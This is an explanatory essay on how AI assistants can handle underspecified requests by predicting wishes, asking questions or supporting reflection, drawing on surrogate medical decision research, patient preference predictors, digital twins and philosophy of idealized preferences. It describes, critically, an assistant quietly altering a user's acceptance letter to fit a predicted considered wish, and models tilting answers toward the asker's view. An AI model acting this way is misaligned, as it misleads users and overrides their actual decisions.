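# Asking users and helping them reflect instead of predicting their considered wishes

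## What can an assistant do when it does not know what the user wants?

An AI assistant is a program, today usually a large language model with access to some tools, that carries out requests in ordinary language. Many requests leave out a detail, which the user may know but not have thought to mention, or may not have decided yet. The assistant can use *preference prediction*, which means inferring the wish from data about the user or similar people, without asking at the time of the decision. It can ask the user a *clarifying question* before acting, to learn something the request left open. Or it can offer *reflection support*, which means helping the user form or examine a preference, such as by setting out tradeoffs, without choosing for them.

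People faced this problem before there were chatbots. Doctors face it with patients who are torn between two treatments, and relatives face it when they must choose for someone who is unconscious. Decision theorists have worked out when the answer to a question is useful enough to justify asking it. Philosophers have argued over whether steering people toward what they would want on reflection respects them or overrides them.

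### A letter accepting a job

Suppose a user asks an assistant to draft a letter accepting a job in another city. Earlier that week she told it that her partner does not want to move, her father is ill and lives ten minutes away, and she applied mainly to see whether she could get the job. She has never said she wants to turn it down.

Writing the letter immediately may well be right, since people go on voicing doubts about decisions they have already made, and she may have settled the matter with her partner last night. But a finished draft can also lead her to stop thinking about a question she hadn't settled. In *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) use the term "premature execution" for carrying out a request before the user has worked out what she wants. They add that the result can feel satisfying in the moment and still work against her longer-term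 goals, and that an early draft can anchor her later thinking. Theirs is a position paper and offers more argument than measurement. Some evidence comes from a small design study in *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026). Participants often said they hadn't thought of changing a screen because it looked polished, yet they made 332 requests for changes once the researchers prompted them. Screen layouts are very different from careers, but a well-written letter can look just as polished. People do sometimes blame the draft afterwards. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, the researchers needed a rule for identifying regret that users attribute to the assistant, and one of their examples is "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired".

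Suppose the assistant predicts that she would decline if she thought it over, and acts on that prediction. If it writes a letter of refusal, she will notice and throw it away. A lukewarm acceptance that asks the employer for more time is worse, because she might send it without noticing that the assistant had changed what she asked for. The prediction rests on three remarks, which she may have made on bad evenings. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published instructions to its models, rules out replacing a user's request with a prediction in this way. A model may politely push back when a request seems to run against the user's interests, but it must respect the user's final decision and must not pursue goals that the user's instructions neither state nor imply.

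A clarifying question might be "Have you decided to take it, or are you still weighing it up?" If she has decided, she can answer in one line and get her letter. If she hasn't, the assistant only confirms its suspicion that she is unsure, and she is no closer to deciding.

With reflection support, the assistant would take up the considerations she raised herself. It might set her reasons for taking the job beside her partner's reluctance and her father's illness, point out which parts of the decision she could reverse later, and mention that employers often grant a few extra days to decide. Then it would write whichever letter she chose. This approach takes the most time of the four, and a user who made up her mind yesterday will hear it as a lecture.

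People disagree about which of these they would want. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, put a very similar case to 1,649 US adults. After a bad day at work, a user with limited savings and no other job to go to asks for a letter of resignation, effective immediately. The assistant can write the letter as requested, or it can first walk the user through savings, health insurance and a possible leave of absence, and then write whatever the user decides. Each participant saw the case twice, with the options in a different order. Of those who gave the same answer both times, 64% preferred the walk-through. The researchers put the same choice to language models, and the newest model they tested from each of six developers chose the walk-through in every trial with a consistent answer. So about a third of these participants preferred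 an option that none of those models chose by default. However, the participants were judging how an assistant should treat an imaginary stranger, and some who favor the walk-through might resent it when the letter is their own.

### Three gaps between a request and a wish

The job letter is missing several things, and they are not missing in the same way.

The start date is an example of an unstated wish, something the user knows or can look up but did not think to mention. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that nobody can realistically anticipate every detail an assistant will need, so the omission is not her fault. The assistant can easily get the date by asking because the answer already exists.

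The tone of the letter is harder. She may want it warm without being gushing, and grateful without sounding surprised that they picked her. If the assistant asks what tone she would like, she will probably answer "professional", which rules out almost nothing. She finds her preference hard to put into words, but she could pick the right version out of three at a glance. *DimSteer* (2026), a paper on controls for AI writing tools, relies on an old principle of interface design, that people recognize things more easily than they recall them. So its tool shows writers the dimensions along which a text could vary, such as directness or deference, and they don't have to come up with these themselves.

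Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of a preference cannot be put into words. They collected 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts, including votes, editors' decisions and prizes. They then compared models that learned directly from the texts and judgments with models that could use only written criteria and automatic checks. The written criteria captured at least 85% of the preference that the full models could predict in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review. The percentages do not apply to one woman and her letter, because they describe group judgments and the researchers excluded individual taste along with noise. But they show that even experienced judges, as a group, base their choices partly on things no one has managed to write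 down.

She may also not have formed a preference yet about whether she wants the job at all. Psychologists call a preference *constructed* when a person forms it while answering or deciding, rather than retrieving a stored one. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) gives a simple model of this. At each turn of a conversation, the user can express only the intents she has already discovered, and the assistant's reply may help her discover another. For example, someone who asks for a poem about an animal sees a draft about a dog and realizes that she wanted the animal to be a pet. If the draft touches on nothing that matters to her, she discovers no new intent.

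*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) provides the clearest support for keeping these gaps apart. It uses a distinction from economics between kinds of product features. Buyers can state a preference about some features, such as price, at once. They can judge others only after seeing examples, and others only after an explanation, as with the choice between viscose and lyocell, on which few people have a view. The researchers asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and asked each of them about ten features. Participants could answer, ask to see examples, or ask for an explanation. None of them answered all ten questions without help. Participants who asked for examples could then state a preference in 85% of cases, and those who asked for an explanation could do so in 75%. The test was lenient, since any written answer counted and nobody checked whether participants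 still held the preference the next day. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone, so an assistant cannot work from a fixed list of things that people know about themselves.

Saracay and colleagues then built simulated shoppers on this pattern and had language models advise them. When questions alone could bring out every preference, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led the shopper to the right item 57% of the time. When some preferences needed examples or an explanation, its success rate was 27.7%. It asked each shopper a median of nine questions, and none of the five models tested volunteered technical explanations. In *AcCoRD* (2026), another set of simulated shopping tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.80 out of 1 on wishes that the shopper held but had not mentioned, and 0.23 on wishes that arose only when the assistant brought up a relevant feature. On travel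 bookings the gap was smaller, 0.88 against 0.65. Stronger models have come out since. Part of the apparent result is also built into the simulations, because the programmers instructed the simulated shopper to deflect general questions about a wish it had not yet formed. The scores still measure how seldom these models mentioned what would have mattered to the user.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), a study in which people described the feed they would like, reports that real participants sometimes answered questions they had no strong feelings about instead of deflecting them. A system can then read too much into a weak signal. The same problem arises when an assistant asks a user whether she really wants the job. She will give some answer, and if it is yes, the assistant cannot tell whether she has decided or just wants to get past the question.

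Unlike in the sweater case, she already knows the relevant facts about her partner, her father and the offer, so examples and explanations won't resolve her uncertainty. She doesn't yet know how much each of them matters relative to the others. The assistant can still help by asking a question, such as whether she would regret staying or going more in five years. This is reflection support rather than a clarifying question because it is meant to get her thinking, not to inform the assistant, and it may help even if she never replies.

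### Actual preferences and considered wishes

So far "what the user wants" has meant two things. An *actual preference* is what a person prefers now, as far as her requests, answers and choices reveal it. A *considered wish* is what she would want after informed and careful reflection. Philosophers call this an idealized preference, and they disagree about whether reflection would lead each person to a single answer. In the example, the user's actual preference seems to be to accept. Her considered wish is unknown and may be the same.

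An assistant might aim past the user's actual preference because that preference may rest on a mistake or an impulse. She may believe that a job offer lapses tonight when the employer would happily wait two weeks, or she may be typing an hour after a flattering phone call or a quarrel at home. People also regret things, often for reasons they could have seen at the time. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a record of someone's choices mixes her values with impulse purchases, addiction and social pressure, without showing which is which. A person who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or is giving in to what others expect of her.

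The same researchers are wary of proposals by economists and philosophers to correct preferences for bias, or to count only those that a person would hold with full information. Somebody has to decide what full information is and which influences count as distortions, and the preferences themselves do not settle that. An assistant that tries to serve the user's considered wish about the job has to take a view on, for example, whether guilt about her father distorts her judgment or is part of it.

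Acting on a prediction of what a user would want on reflection can lead to *hidden paternalism*, in which an assistant overrides her actual wish while claiming to serve her considered one. The assistant that quietly weakens the acceptance letter does this, and it justifies the change by what a more thoughtful version of the user would want, though nobody can consult that version. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper in favor of building AI that supports human flourishing, leaves open when a system may resist a user's stated preferences for her longer-term good, and who would have the standing to define that good.

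### How the responses combine

An assistant can hardly predict, ask or support reflection without also doing one of the other two, though the three are easy to distinguish in theory. Asking requires prediction because the assistant could ask the user about her salary, her notice period, her father or the font, and has to guess which answer would change the letter. Edelman and colleagues go further, arguing that because a person could be asked to make infinitely many comparisons, anyone who picks a few is already relying on some theory of what people care about.

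The wording of a question also depends on what the assistant is unsure of. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that can close the blinds in an office. If the assistant is relying on what most people like, it should ask about the user's general habit. If it knows her habit but not the situation, it should ask whether she is working at the screen right now. If a sensor is briefly unreliable, it should wait without disturbing her.

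An assistant can also predict the answer instead of asking, provided the user sees the prediction and can correct it. The same paper suggests pairing each prediction with quick replies such as "not true for me" or "only when I am alone". OpenAI gives its models similar advice. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume she means the city in New York, answer, and invite her to say if she meant another Rochester. But if a user asks for a Valentine's card for her husband, the model should first find out something about him, because a generic card would be of little use. For the job letter, the assistant could fill in a start date from an earlier message and flag it.

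This works for the date because the user can see at once if it is wrong. It is less safe for a wish she has not formed, since she has nothing to check the prediction against and may adopt it. In the study of social media feeds, participants often adopted, edited or reacted against the system's suggestions, which influenced their final preferences. The researchers concluded that a system should present its suggestions as provisional.

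*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) used a language model's guesses about people's standards to help them reflect. Participants commented on a simulated agent picking apples among its neighbors' orchards, or on dilemmas for a self-driving car. The model then guessed which features each participant was judging by and suggested others to consider, and the participant explained why these did or did not matter. Afterwards, everyone labeled 50 new scenarios. Across 30 participants, the system that held this conversation predicted the labels 9 to 12% more accurately than one that only collected comments. The improvement may have come from participants becoming clearer about their own standards or from the model having more of their words to work from, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

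In the job letter example, the assistant might tell the user that she has mentioned her partner and her father several times this week but hardly mentioned the work itself, and ask whether that reflects how she sees the choice. She could answer that she talks about the work with other people. If the assistant is going to raise this, it should do so before writing the letter, because once she has the letter she may only be checking it for typos.

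## How accurately can a person's wishes be predicted?

An assistant drafting a job letter can check a guess about the user by asking her, but doctors can't ask an unconscious patient. Medical researchers have therefore spent more than thirty years measuring how well other people, and more recently computers, can predict what someone would choose.

When a patient can't make medical decisions, doctors look first for an *advance directive*, a document stating which treatments she would want in that situation. Most people never complete one, and those who do often fail to foresee the circumstances that arise. Doctors then turn to a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, who decides on the patient's behalf. The surrogate is supposed to give the answer the patient would have given, even if the surrogate would choose differently. Often there is no medically correct answer. For example, a treatment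 may offer a longer life with severe disability, and people disagree about whether they would want that.

### How well do relatives predict?

Researchers test surrogates' predictions with patients who can still answer, because nobody can ask a patient in a coma what she wants. They describe an imagined illness, ask the patient what treatment she would want, and separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer. In one scenario, the patient imagines that she has been in a coma for a few months after a stroke, breathing by machine and unlikely to wake, and says whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped.

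*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs, found that surrogates were right 68% of the time. Random guesses on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and having already discussed the patient's wishes did not improve accuracy.

Some studies contradict that last result. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which compares studies of scenarios involving cognitive impairment, lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which prior discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss her values with a researcher predicted her wishes more accurately than surrogates who had not. Accuracy in that study ranged from 17% to 97% depending on the scenario, so an overall average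 hides large differences. However, *I Wish I Knew*, a study of what older adults know about their partners' wishes, cites research in which discussion only made surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know", so discussion may make surrogates more confident without making them more accurate.

Surrogates could well predict less accurately in real decisions than in these tests, because they have to take in unfamiliar medical facts while grieving, which nobody in the studies had to do. Doctors are not a good substitute for relatives, since several studies found their predictions less accurate.

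### Predicting from people like the patient

If a wife is right about two times in three, a stranger with good statistics might be as accurate. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, who also wrote the 2006 review, tested this in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), using a rule that ignores who the patient is. They drew the rule from surveys of the American public. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and that she doesn't want it if the chance is smaller.

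The researchers applied the rule to scenarios from the earlier studies. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because the usable scenarios were the easier ones, about familiar things such as comas and resuscitation. Many scenarios gave no odds of recovery, so for those the researchers had the rule predict "yes" where the wording was hopeful and "no" where it was gloomy.

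A rule like this scores well because most people agree. In one of the surveys behind it, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Predicting "no" for everyone would be right about that 75% but wrong about everyone who would want to be kept alive. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a method detects differences between individuals or just predicts the most common answer.

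In *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, Rid and Wendler (2014) describe how predictions could also use the differences between people. Their Patient Preference Predictor (PPP) would start from a survey of a representative sample of adults, with 110 to 130 questions. Most would cover the respondents themselves, including their age, religion, current health, fear of death and experience with hospitals. Six would cover general goals, such as whether they would rather prolong their lives even if the quality fell. Respondents would then say what they wanted in 10 to 20 imagined situations. Each situation would specify how impaired they were, how burdensome and risky the treatment would be, how likely each possible outcome was, and how long it would last.

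A statistical model would then estimate how people's characteristics correlate with their choices. Rid and Wendler give the example of a 57-year-old woman with a college education, unconscious after a head injury, with a less than 1% chance of recovering her ability to reason and communicate. Her doctors would enter these facts and receive an estimate of how likely she is to want treatment. They would use the estimate only if her wishes were unclear and no option was clearly best for her medically, and they would still make the decision with her family.

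Predictions based on the average person's preference were already as accurate as surrogates' predictions, so Rid and Wendler expected predictions tailored to the patient to be more accurate, though not perfect. Real cases vary more than 20 scenarios can, and two doctors may disagree about whether a patient's impairment is moderate or severe. The details about the patient also come mostly from her family, who may get them wrong, for instance by assuming she is as religious as they are.

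Nobody built a PPP with machine learning for another eleven years. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a large European survey on health and aging to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, a second used information that a hospital would probably have in its electronic records, and a third added richer information about the person's own preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, on participants whose answers the researchers had held back from training. All three models predicted more accurately than the participants' partners did.

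This is the strongest test so far of a predictor in medicine, because the sample is large and the partners faced the same question about the same people. Even the model restricted to demographic data was more accurate than the partners. But the test covered only one question in one country, and 70.6% accuracy still means a wrong answer for about three people in ten. That figure is not directly comparable to the 68% in the older review, because the scenarios there were different and some may have been harder.

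Language models have reached similar accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-4, now an old model, a sample of choices between treatments and had it predict others. It was right 70.5% of the time in the main experiment. In another, it was right only 53% of the time with five sample questions and 64% with ten, and further questions added little. It did better when the treatments differed in more obvious ways. In a follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng and colleagues point out that the figure of about 70% came from data in which preferences were much alike. It was still unclear whether a model could predict the choices of people whose preferences differ.

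### Predicting from the patient's own words

A prediction based on other people's answers may be right about a patient but have nothing to do with her reasons, and some philosophers object that relying on it fails to respect her autonomy. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tried to meet that objection with a predictor they call the P4. They would fine-tune a large language model on text from the patient, which means training it further on this smaller collection so that its output resembles it. The text might include her emails, social media posts and records of her earlier treatment decisions. They also suggested versions based on her answers to hypothetical medical questions, on experiments designed to bring out her values, and on what her relatives report about her.

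Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that this can't work as intended. In her view, the P4 is meant to match what the patient would have chosen and to rely on evidence about that particular patient, since otherwise it is no better than the PPP. Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralyzed.

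Suppose that a month before the crash, Alice told a close friend in a long exchange of messages that she could imagine nothing worse than such a life. A P4 trained on her messages would probably predict that she would refuse life support. But the P4 is unnecessary here, because anyone who finds the message can draw the same conclusion, and can also see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking. Fine-tuning discards these details.

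If Alice never wrote anything that bears on the question, the P4 will still produce an answer, drawn from patterns in the text of millions of other people. The PPP also relies on data from other people, but a family reading the P4's answer will believe it comes from Alice. This makes the P4 unhelpful here and possibly misleading, and the family may find the answer even harder to doubt if it is written in her style.

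Marchegiani thinks the evidence about a person's wishes is most often mixed. For example, Alice spent most of her life in a church that regards withdrawing life support as a sin, and years of her messages reflect that view. Recently she has confided doubts to a friend, but she repeats the old view to her family because she is afraid they will judge her. A model fine-tuned on her messages will tend to reproduce the view that appears most often in them, which may be the one she was giving up.

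Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead, the Patient Preference Retriever. A doctor types in the question, and a language model turns it into two opposite statements, one in favor of treatment and one against. The tool searches the patient's messages and records for passages close in meaning to either statement. It lists them word for word in two groups, each with its date, its source and a link to the original, and the family and doctors decide what the passages show about the patient's wishes. Marchegiani admits that this exposes more of the patient's private life than a P4 would, and that relatives may get conflicting quotations and no answer. She regards the second point as an advantage because the evidence does conflict.

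Marchegiani's dilemma is convincing when a person has left a clear recent statement, which is better evidence than any model's paraphrase of it, and when their writing holds no trace of a wish for a model to extract. It is less convincing when the person has made dozens of remarks about pain, independence or their children, none of them decisive, because together those remarks might support a good prediction. Her retriever would present the remarks and leave the inference to the person's relatives, the group whose predictions were 68% accurate. Whether a page of quotations would improve that accuracy is unknown. Marchegiani concedes in a note that a P4's accuracy without direct evidence is an empirical question. She wants any P4 tested against her retriever as well as against surrogates, and thinks it would have to be more accurate by a significant margin to make up for being opaque.

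Two earlier critics also feared that a P4 would fall back on the views most common in its general training data. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, treat this as a technical problem. How strongly a fine-tuned model reflects the patient's text depends on choices such as how much of the model the developers retrain and how many times they train it on her data, and only experiments can show what works. They add that a P4 can give reasons for its prediction. It might cite an email in which a man wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive in that state. His family could then judge how much weight to give the email.

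The two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to. A family that can open the email has most of what Marchegiani wants. But a language model may also produce a plausible reason that doesn't correspond to any email, and she notes that there is no reliable way to trace a fine-tuned model's output back to a particular message. A predictor would therefore need a search tool alongside it for its reasons to be of any use.

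Earp and colleagues also discuss the suggestion that a P4 could draft an advance directive for a person to correct while she is well. Her corrections would themselves be evidence of her wishes, so the prediction would only have to be good enough to get her started.

### Predictors that question the patient first

A predictor can also question the patient while she is still well, before it predicts anything. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the web page of a project that some of the P4's inventors work on, describes a system that takes people through structured scenarios, learns how their priorities shift between them, and applies this to new medical situations. The page reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. It doesn't give the number of participants or say whether they saw the system's suggestion before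 answering. If they did, some may have gone along with it. The university now calls the system a "patient co-pilot" that should make tradeoffs explicit and point out inconsistencies. This is closer to helping people reflect than to the original plan of speaking for someone who can't.

Marchegiani objects to this kind of predictor too. A patient well enough to answer questions about a series of scenarios is well enough to write an advance directive, which might be a better use of her time. But a directive covers only the situations she thought of. If her answers show how she weighs independence against survival, a model could in principle use them to predict her wishes about an illness that nobody mentioned.

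### Digital twins

Outside medicine, researchers build "digital twins" of individuals. These are language models that are given a large amount of information about one person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. Researchers can reach the people being modeled, so they can check the answers on a larger scale than hospital studies can.

In the best-known example, Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model to create a twin of each person. The twins answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports scores of 0.83 for twins built from the interviews, 0.86 for twins that also had survey data, and 0.74 for twins with only demographic information. In economic games, where participants make decisions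 about money, the score was 0.66.

The twin's score of 0.86 is its accuracy divided by how consistently participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. It is easy to misread as meaning that the twin gave the right answer 86% of the time. Marchegiani, for example, describes the study as getting preferences right 84% of the time. Earp and colleagues explain the measure correctly, but then suggest that accuracy of about 85% would far exceed what most surrogates achieve. The surrogates' 68% is a plain percentage of right answers, so the two figures are on different scales.

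The Twin-2K-500 dataset contains 2,058 people's answers to 500 questions each, with 88 of the questions set aside for testing. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the basic twins were right 71.7% of the time, or about 87.7% of the participants' own consistency. Together, these figures imply that participants matched their own earlier answers only about 82% of the time. A twin can therefore score in the high eighties after adjusting for participants' consistency and still get more than a quarter of its answers wrong.

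Giving a twin more information about a person improved its predictions in the interview study, but made almost no difference in a large test by Peng and colleagues using the Twin-2K-500 data. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) summarizes the results. Twins with a person's full set of hundreds of answers had an accuracy of 0.748, while twins with only demographic facts had 0.746, and the difference was not statistically significant.

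Peng and colleagues also measured the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they stood for. It averaged 0.20, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A twin can be right three times out of four despite such a low correlation, for the same reason that the rule about comas did so well. If most people give much the same answer, a twin that gives the usual answer will be accurate but will hardly distinguish one person from another.

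*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same thing with personality tests. The researchers had models fill in questionnaires on behalf of particular people, using text those people had written. Errors were small on average, but the models' answers often stayed close to the population average. GPT-4 did best, but it too succeeded only on certain traits. The researchers looked separately at people with unusually high or low scores, for whom a model that guesses the average will be furthest off.

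Digital twins are also more stereotypical than the people they model. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports that the Twin-2K-500 twins were easier to predict from a few facts in their profiles than the actual people were. For example, the twin of a devout, conservative 70-year-old might answer every question as his profile would suggest, but the man himself will have a few opinions that would surprise his neighbors. Someone who had to decide about his life support would most want to know those opinions.

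It isn't clear why the interviews helped so much more than the 500 answers. One possible reason is that the interviews covered politics and social questions, as the General Social Survey does, so the twin already had something close to the answer. The form of the information may matter too. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) reports that summarizing the interviews hardly reduced accuracy, while a summary of someone's Twin-2K-500 answers did worse than the full record. If relevance matters more than volume, an assistant with years of a user's messages might have very little evidence of how she would choose between a job and her father.

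A model may also change its prediction when asked again. Most of the evidence concerns language models in general, and few researchers have tested whether a model consistently infers the same wishes for a particular person. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) collects several warning signs. A model may give contradictory answers when asked which candidates are correct and then which are incorrect. When models play a character in a political debate, their answers drift back toward the model's default positions. Models trained on human feedback tend to adjust their answers to the views of whoever is asking, so a daughter who types "Mom wouldn't want this, would she?" may get the answer she is leaning toward.

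Earp and colleagues accept that wording can change a P4's answer, and they propose restricting hospitals to prompts that developers have tested. They point out that wording can also influence human surrogates. Tested prompts would make the answers more consistent, but a model that always returns its default opinion is also consistent, so developers have to check both consistency and how well the predictions distinguish one person from another.

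### What counts as a correct prediction

In nearly all of these studies, a prediction counts as correct if it matches what the person said when a researcher asked. Researchers seldom help the person think the matter through first and then compare the prediction with what she concludes. The figures therefore measure how accurately stated preferences can be predicted, and applying them to considered wishes requires a further assumption.

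The assumption may be harmless for questions such as resuscitation, which people have thought about before or hold firm religious views on, but it is doubtful for others. In *Can surrogates really know patients' wishes?*, an article for clinicians, Wendler remarks that people are unsure of their own preferences about scenarios that would radically change their mental state, such as Alzheimer's disease. Surrogates also misjudge these cases more often. If a wife answers with little conviction and her husband predicts a different answer, it is hard to tell which of them is wrong about what she wants.

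Rid and Wendler saw this problem and wanted the PPP's survey to record considered preferences. They planned to inform respondents properly and to reduce the effect of known biases, such as those that distort how people judge life with an illness they have never had. The Swiss predictor, however, used data from a general survey on health, aging and retirement that was not designed for this purpose.

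Earp and colleagues want the P4 to base its recommendations on a patient's deeper values, even when fear or a passing mood would lead the patient to choose differently. For example, they think it should recommend intravenous medication that fits a man's deeper values even if he would have refused it out of fear of needles. Yet the main test they propose compares predictions with what competent people say they would want in hypothetical scenarios. If this man took part and said he would refuse the medication, the test would count the P4's recommendation as an error.

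They also suggest studying patients who lose the capacity to decide and later regain it, and comparing the predictions with what these patients say before and after. This test would be closer to real decisions, but illness can change what a person wants, so a recovered patient may not be able to report what she would have said earlier. A direct test of considered wishes is easier to run with healthy people. Researchers would record a prediction, give each participant time, information and help with the decision, and then see what she chose. Her choice would show whether the prediction was right only if careful thought would lead her to the same answer however she was helped.

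## Does reflection have a single outcome that could be predicted?

Suppose the woman with the job offer takes a month to decide. She visits the city, talks to her partner, asks her father's doctor what to expect, and turns the job down, as a predictor had forecast. Perhaps she would have accepted if she had seen the doctor first and the city last. In that case, the forecast was right only for the order in which she happened to do these things.

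The worry amounts to a short argument:

1. A prediction of someone's considered wish can be correct only if there is a fact about what she would want after reflection.
2. What she would want depends on the order in which she considers things, on how the options are described, and on how long she reflects.
3. So reflection may have several possible results, and there may be no neutral way to pick the one that a prediction should match.

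### The fully informed adviser

People sometimes want things that turn out badly for them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. *Full-information accounts* of a person's good handle such cases by appealing to what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Richard Brandt proposed an influential version in 1979, on which the desires that count are those that would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the facts. In 1986 Peter Railton revised the idea so that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and perfectly rational version of her would want her actual self to want. The revision matters because the actual woman has a very good reason to visit a city before moving there, which she would lack if she already knew everything.

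If Railton's account works, a prediction is correct if it matches the advice this better-informed self would give. Connie Rosati raised two objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. The first is that the adviser may be too unlike the person. For example, suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to know how this feels to them, but if she has little empathy herself, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her. Rosati compares her to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary chocolate-loving self would order the chocolate pie. Norlin replies that whether real people would care about their adviser's wishes is an empirical question.

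Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. To compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness, the adviser would have to appreciate each from the inside, and normally only a certain sort of person can appreciate each one. An adviser who could become both sorts of person might have no personality left on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks this shows only that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

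Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that the whole approach is unworkable. As Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism*, some facts about a life can be learned only by living it, so the adviser would have to try out each possible life. If she lives them one after another, the order matters because she remembers the earlier ones. A quiet life in her home town, for example, will feel different to her than to someone who has known nothing else. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she avoids that problem, but her verdicts at different stages may conflict and something has to combine them.

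Gwern's main reply is that Sobel asks for an adviser who never makes a mistake, which no ethical theory could supply. People compare ice cream flavors well enough without a perfect method, and an imperfect adviser might be good enough too. This would be a good reply if there were already a correct ranking of lives for the adviser to approximate. But in a full-information account, the adviser's verdict is what makes one life better for the person than another. A reader's comment on Gwern's post quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who explains the difficulty with the example of a watch. We keep its battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and we would have no such reason to do so if the time were whatever the watch showed.

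Norlin also points out that Rosati's objections apply only to accounts that require *all* the information. Rosati speaks of ordinary good conditions, in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available to her. Doctors and designers of assistants usually mean something this modest when they talk about what a person would want on reflection. Under this standard, nobody has to experience many different lives, and psychologists can study real people to see whether the route their reflection takes affects the result.

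### Preferences that change with the question

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews more than twenty years of evidence that people often build a preference while answering. In one experiment, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered bets to people on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, using chips worth 25 cents. In one typical pair, the safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average:

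- safe bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 9
- long shot: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9

Participants chose the two bets about equally often. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, and about 88% put the higher price on the long shot. Among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% did the same, a pattern psychologists call a *preference reversal*.

A person who sticks to such a pattern can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose she prefers the safe bet but values it at $2 and the long shot at $3. An experimenter sells her the long shot for $3, lets her swap it for the safe bet, and buys that back for $2. She is a dollar poorer and holds no bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

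The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments to discredit the finding. They tested explanations such as weak incentives, bargaining habits, and the possibility that people behave oddly around psychologists. The reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them in experimental markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, all of which are absent when someone chooses a job.

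Slovic's explanation is that each way of asking draws attention to different things. When people name a price, they think in money, so they give a lot of weight to the size of the prize. When they choose, they rely on whatever seems most important, because that makes the choice easier to justify. In a question about road safety, 67% of people chose a program that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Others saw the same two programs with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programs equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the program that saved more lives.

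Ethical judgments about medical treatments also depend on how people are asked. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) reports three studies in which a total of 500 people judged the ethics of funding different cancer treatments. In each pair, one treatment was more effective and the other was easier on patients. Participants gave more weight to effectiveness when they filled in a missing number than when they chose or gave ratings, and more when they saw the treatments side by side than one at a time. They were judging programs for other people, so the results don't show how patients choose their own treatment.

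A predictor trained on someone's choices could therefore predict her choices correctly and still be wrong about how much she will say each option is worth. Slovic does not treat either answer as her real preference.

Reflection might remove such inconsistencies, as a defender of prediction can argue, since the gamblers were answering quickly. But a gambler who notices the conflict could become perfectly consistent by changing either her prices or her choice, and the odds don't determine which she should change.

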